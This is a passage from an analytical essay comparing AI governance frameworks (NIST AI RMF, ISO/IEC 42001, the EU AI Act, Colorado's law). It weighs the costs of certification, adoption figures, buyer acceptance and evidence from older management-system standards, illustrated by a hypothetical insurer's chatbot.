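The AI RMF divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and culture, and supports the other three. *Map* involves identifying what a system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* involves testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* involves deciding what to do about them, including whether to release the system. The framework lists 72 outcomes under these functions, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems.

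A company can pick the NIST framework outcomes that suit it. NIST does not audit companies or issue certificates, and, like ISO 42001, its framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A company's claim that it "follows the NIST framework" is therefore its own assessment. An ISO 42001 certificate is stronger evidence because an outside auditor has examined the company.

NIST's mapping between the framework and the final draft of ISO 42001 lists the clauses and controls related to each outcome. It is useful for finding the relevant parts of the standard, but it does not establish that a company that meets a listed clause has achieved the outcome. It could hardly do so, because many of the outcomes are broad enough for two companies to meet them in very different ways.

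Autio and colleagues published the final version of their generative AI profile in July 2024. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions, about half as many actions as in the April draft that Shattuck and Stewart used for their library. One of the risks is "confabulation", in which a model produces false content that sounds confident. Our insurer's chatbot does this when it wrongly tells a customer that storm damage is not covered.

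The texts handle that problem as follows:

| Text | What it asks | What it means for the insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Measurable objectives where practicable; testing and monitoring (controls A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.6) | The insurer sets its 2% limit and tests 500 questions; an auditor checks that it did |
| EU AI Act | Testing before release against thresholds fixed in advance (Article 9), for high-risk systems only | No duty to test for this chatbot; the health pricing model does need such tests |
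| NIST AI RMF and profile | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, with its limits on record (Measure 2.5); a check of the sources it cites | The insurer also checks that each policy clause the chatbot cites exists; nobody audits this |

The middle row is surprising because a wrong answer from the chatbot can cost a customer a roof repair, yet the binding law addresses its accuracy the least. A company that looked only at the Act might not test the chatbot at all.

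The framework may also change. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's mapping refers to version 1.0 of the framework, so a revision would make parts of the mapping out of date. Removing the climate change references would also create at least one difference from ISO 42001, which requires companies to decide whether climate change is relevant to their management system.

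### Colorado's law

Colorado went further than the EU in giving ISO 42001 legal weight. Its Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, required companies that use high-risk AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance to run a risk management programme. The law named the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether a programme was reasonable, and it accepted other recognised frameworks that were at least as strict. It also offered a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation while otherwise complying with one of these frameworks. The test was whether the company followed the framework, so a certificate would have been useful evidence but was neither necessary nor conclusive. In August 2025 legislators postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite the law. The 2024 wording is therefore a poor basis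 for planning, and a company with customers in Colorado would need to check which of these provisions remain before relying on the defence.

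## Do management systems help companies govern AI at scale?

A management system probably reduces the work of governing each additional use of AI, at least in a company with dozens of uses. There is less evidence that a certificate saves buyers much work. Direct studies of ISO 42001 are scarce, so the best evidence on whether such systems reduce harm comes from older standards for workplace safety and the environment.

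### The cost of each additional use

In Shattuck's texts, the savings come from a shared inventory, sorting by risk and reusing controls. Suppose our invented insurer has no common system and spends ten days assessing each of its 40 use cases from scratch, or 400 days in total. A management system takes 150 days to set up, after which a low-risk use takes two days to assess and a high-risk use takes eight. With 30 low-risk and 10 high-risk uses, the total falls to 290 days. A company with only eight uses in the same proportions would spend 178 days with the system and 80 without it. The system starts to save time at about 24 uses.

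Most of the time saved in this example comes from doing less work on low-risk uses, so the saving depends on sorting uses correctly by risk. If the insurer mistakes a high-risk use for a low-risk one, it saves another six days but may miss a serious problem.

Reusable controls also save less work than they seem to, because the insurer designs a control once but someone has to operate it every day. If the chatbot refuses 1,000 questions a month and an employee needs three minutes to check each refusal, that control alone takes 50 hours a month.

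Clayton Utz, reportedly the first Australian law firm to get the certificate, is a real example. According to *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026), the firm adapted the Australian government's AI ethics principles to legal work and turned them into action points, performance indicators and a governance framework. In its policy, the firm tells lawyers to ground their queries in reliable sources, check citations and take responsibility for the output. Checking citations is a good reusable control because it works equally well for a contract memo and a court filing, but lawyers have to actually do it. The global firm Pinsent Masons had been criticised a month earlier because filings drafted by a junior lawyer contained AI hallucinations that the responsible partner and solicitor had not reviewed (So, 2026).

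None of these savings requires a certificate. The insurer could keep the same inventory and reuse the same controls without hiring an outside auditor. An audit may still help by giving managers a deadline and a reason to finish the work.

### What auditors and certified companies report

Sigman (2025) works for Schellman, an audit firm that sells certification. In *ISO 42001*, he says stage 1 of the audit typically takes one or two days and stage 2 takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. He advises companies to wait until the whole system is running, they have carried out internal audits and dealt with the findings, and the evidence is ready. This preparation probably costs far more than the audit itself, although neither Sigman nor Clayton Utz gives a price.

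Sigman says a company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security can reuse much of its work on risk assessment, internal audit, incident response and performance monitoring, and have its security and AI management systems audited together. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, did this, according to iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). Clayton Utz had held the security certificate for 11 years, so the two firms' experience is a poor guide for a company starting from nothing.

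Sigman's advice also counts against the unqualified no that Shattuck, Doria and Aldana gave to companies hoping to adapt their existing procedures to AI. A security procedure won't assess a particular use of AI, but if Sigman is right, a company can adapt many of the processes that support that assessment, such as internal audits.

It is harder to find out how often companies fail audits, or why, because companies announce their successes and have little reason to publicize their failures. Dynascale's auditors found no nonconformities, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025. A clean audit could reflect either a good system or a lenient auditor.

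### What software can do

Credo AI claims that the platform it sells immediately meets 45% of the standard's requirements, but it did not publish how it counted them. According to Gamboa, the figure includes controlling documents, setting up processes for risk and impact assessment, assigning responsibilities, enabling review by top management and establishing internal audits. Credo AI gives customers guidance and templates for the remaining requirements.

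Several items on that list still depend on people. Software can schedule a management review, circulate the chatbot's error figures and store the minutes, but managers have to read the figures and make decisions. Counting requirements also treats tracking document versions as equal to assessing how a system could affect its users, so a platform that met 45% of the requirements might save much less than 45% of the work.

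Testing is one of the most useful things to automate. The insurer could have software run its 500 test questions every time the supplier changes the language model, and alert the head of customer service if the error rate rises above 2%. People would still have to decide whether 2% is acceptable and whether the questions are hard enough.

Customer testimonials are weaker evidence still. In Credo AI's *The Leaders of AI Governance*, a page of customer and partner material, Mastercard's chief data officer, Andrew Reiskind, credits features such as AI Registry with helping the company keep control of all its AI use cases. Shattuck announced that product in July 2023, so his statement is about the closest a customer comes to confirming her argument for a registry. Another customer, the data scientist Brian DeAngelis, says the platform made compliance at least ten times faster than doing it manually,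 but he was talking about the EU AI Act, not ISO 42001. Credo AI chose both statements, and neither comes with figures that a reader could check.

### How many companies are certified

The ISO Survey, the main international count of management-system certificates, included ISO 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counts more than 3.28 million accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025 across all the standards it covers, including 1,611,729 for quality management (ISO 9001) and 739,390 for environmental management (ISO 14001). The survey's tables are a better source for the number of ISO 42001 certificates than company announcements, which give much rougher figures.

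For example, *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, puts the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 400 in October 2026. It cites no source, and the company has an incentive to make its certificate sound rare. Even a correct figure might not match the survey, which counts certificates instead of organisations and leaves out those issued by unaccredited bodies.

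Still, adoption seems low. The certification body BSI (2026) wrote in April that only a small number of organisations had obtained the certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. If Aventra's figure is about right, that is more than 240 for every certified AI management system. ISO/IEC 27001 has had many more years to spread, so the gap does not prove that companies have rejected the newer standard.

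In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and people at competing institutions, to find out why uptake of AI standards is low. The interviewees named ISO 42001 as one of the few AI standards that companies were beginning to use. They attributed the low uptake to weak incentives and an overwhelming number of similar documents from industry groups and government institutes. Roberts and Ziosi focused on fairness in language models and chose interviewees for variety, so their study is better for suggesting explanations than for measuring how common they are.

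### Do buyers accept the certificate?

Certification could save buyers work. A supplier with 200 business customers might have to answer 200 questionnaires about how it manages AI. If every customer accepted the same certificate, one audit could replace most of those questionnaires.

Companies want reassurance about AI. KPMG Canada (2026), which got its own certificate in August, reports that boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI and whether the right controls are in place. In its survey, 82% of Canadian business leaders said that concerns about data security, privacy and risk were making them pause or slow parts of their AI strategy. KPMG also advises clients on these questions. An executive with such concerns may want a supplier to have a certificate and still insist on a full review.

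The best evidence of demand from a buyer is Microsoft's supplier programme, which Sigman says requires ISO 42001 certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. This gives those suppliers a strong reason to get certified, but Microsoft may require the certificate in addition to its other checks. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that many buyers have this kind of power. In some industries a few dominant customers can force their suppliers to certify, but the customers for a general-purpose language model are spread across the economy.

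Suppliers make larger claims. Aventra Group says its certificate lets clients "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months, but it names no client that has done so. Airship (2026), which sells customer-experience software, also promises simpler procurement. Simon Newcomb, head of AI at Clayton Utz, makes a more careful and believable claim. He told So that clients increasingly ask how the firm manages AI risks, and that the certificate is "part of our answer".

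If the risk of an AI system depends on its context, as Shattuck holds, a supplier's auditor cannot assess how each customer will use it, so the supplier's certificate cannot replace a buyer's own checks. The insurer's model supplier might have an excellent management system and still know nothing about storm-damage claims. Its certificate could let the insurer skip questions about staff training, internal audits and incident reporting, but the insurer would still have to test its chatbot on its own policies.

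### Evidence from older standards

The most encouraging study is about OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO 42001, it requires processes and procedures rather than a level of performance. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. It matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

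Viswanathan and colleagues also found that the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. A buyer who wants a safer supplier can benefit from both this existing difference and the improvement that certification causes, but a company deciding whether to get certified should consider only the improvement. Careful companies may also be the first to apply for ISO 42001 certification, which would make the standard look more effective than it is.

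Research on ISO 14001 is much less encouraging. Across a sample of facilities, those with the certificate did not differ significantly in environmental performance from those without it. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard poorly also did not differ significantly from uncertified ones. Performance depended on how well a facility implemented the requirements, and some had adopted the certificate for legitimacy without changing much in their daily work. This paper compliance is a problem for buyers because good and poor implementers can show them the same certificate.

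ISO 9001 shows that a standard can be good for business without reducing harm much. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) found that among employers that survived, those that adopted the standard had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. This is not much of a failure, since quality management isn't mainly about injuries, but it does mean that a certified company's commercial success is poor evidence that its AI is safe.

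The safety study is the strongest of these results, and it shows that a standard for processes can improve real outcomes. But injuries are fairly easy to count, they happen to a company's own workers, and the employer often bears part of the cost. AI, like pollution, often harms outsiders, such as the policyholder whom the chatbot wrongly turns away, so ISO 14001 is probably the closer comparison for these harms. There is more reason to expect an improvement like the one in workplace safety when AI mistakes cost the company itself money, such as when the chatbot promises to cover damage that the policy excludes.

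A similar study of ISO 42001 would need to measure AI harm the same way at certified and uncertified companies. A 20% fall in "AI incidents" would mean little if one company counted every wrong answer and another counted only lawsuits.

### Objections and replies

**Paperwork may replace testing.** The findings on ISO 14001 make this a serious worry. A company could meet ISO 42001's documentation requirements while running tests that are far too easy. The usual reply is that the standard requires testing and monitoring, so an auditor can at least catch a company that has done neither. Because ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, Roberts and Ziosi think bodies like ISO should concentrate on management practices and leave detailed technical tests to faster groups, such as the industry consortium MLCommons. The insurer could then require an outside benchmark in its release process,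 and its auditor could check that the insurer had run it. This division of work seems sensible, provided someone keeps the benchmark up to date.

**A company can choose a narrow scope.** When AWS announced its certification in November 2024, the certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers using other AWS services could not rely on it. The Danish company Auditdata's certificate covers the use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes, among other things, and expressly does not authorise the labelling of products. But both companies disclose their scope, so a buyer can check it quickly. Starting with a few systems may also be the only practical option for a large company.

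**The company pays its own auditor.** An auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Accreditation is the main safeguard. Sigman explains that an accreditation body watches the certification body carry out an audit, reviews its methods and its staff's competence, and repeats the process every year. He also recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first certified against ISO 42001 before the final draft was out. Companies that want an accredited auditor may have few to choose from. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in September that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certification bodies for the standard.

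Certificates can still have value despite the conflict of interest. Companies also pay for their own safety audits, and Viswanathan and colleagues still found fewer injuries after certification. AI auditors might do worse, because a missing machine guard is easier to spot than a weak set of test questions.

**A yearly audit is too slow for AI.** Some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed feared that a certificate for a language model could quickly lose its value, because the models change constantly. They thought that certifying the organisation, as ISO 42001 does, might work better. A good process for handling changes can outlast any particular model.

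If a supplier updates the software behind an insurer's chatbot every two months, the chatbot will run on about six versions between annual audits. The auditor can check whether the insurer reassessed the risks each time, but too late to help a customer who received a wrong answer in the meantime. Automatic tests after every update would catch many of these errors sooner. ISO 42001 requires monitoring but lets the company decide how often to do it, so a buyer should ask when the supplier last tested the version now in use.
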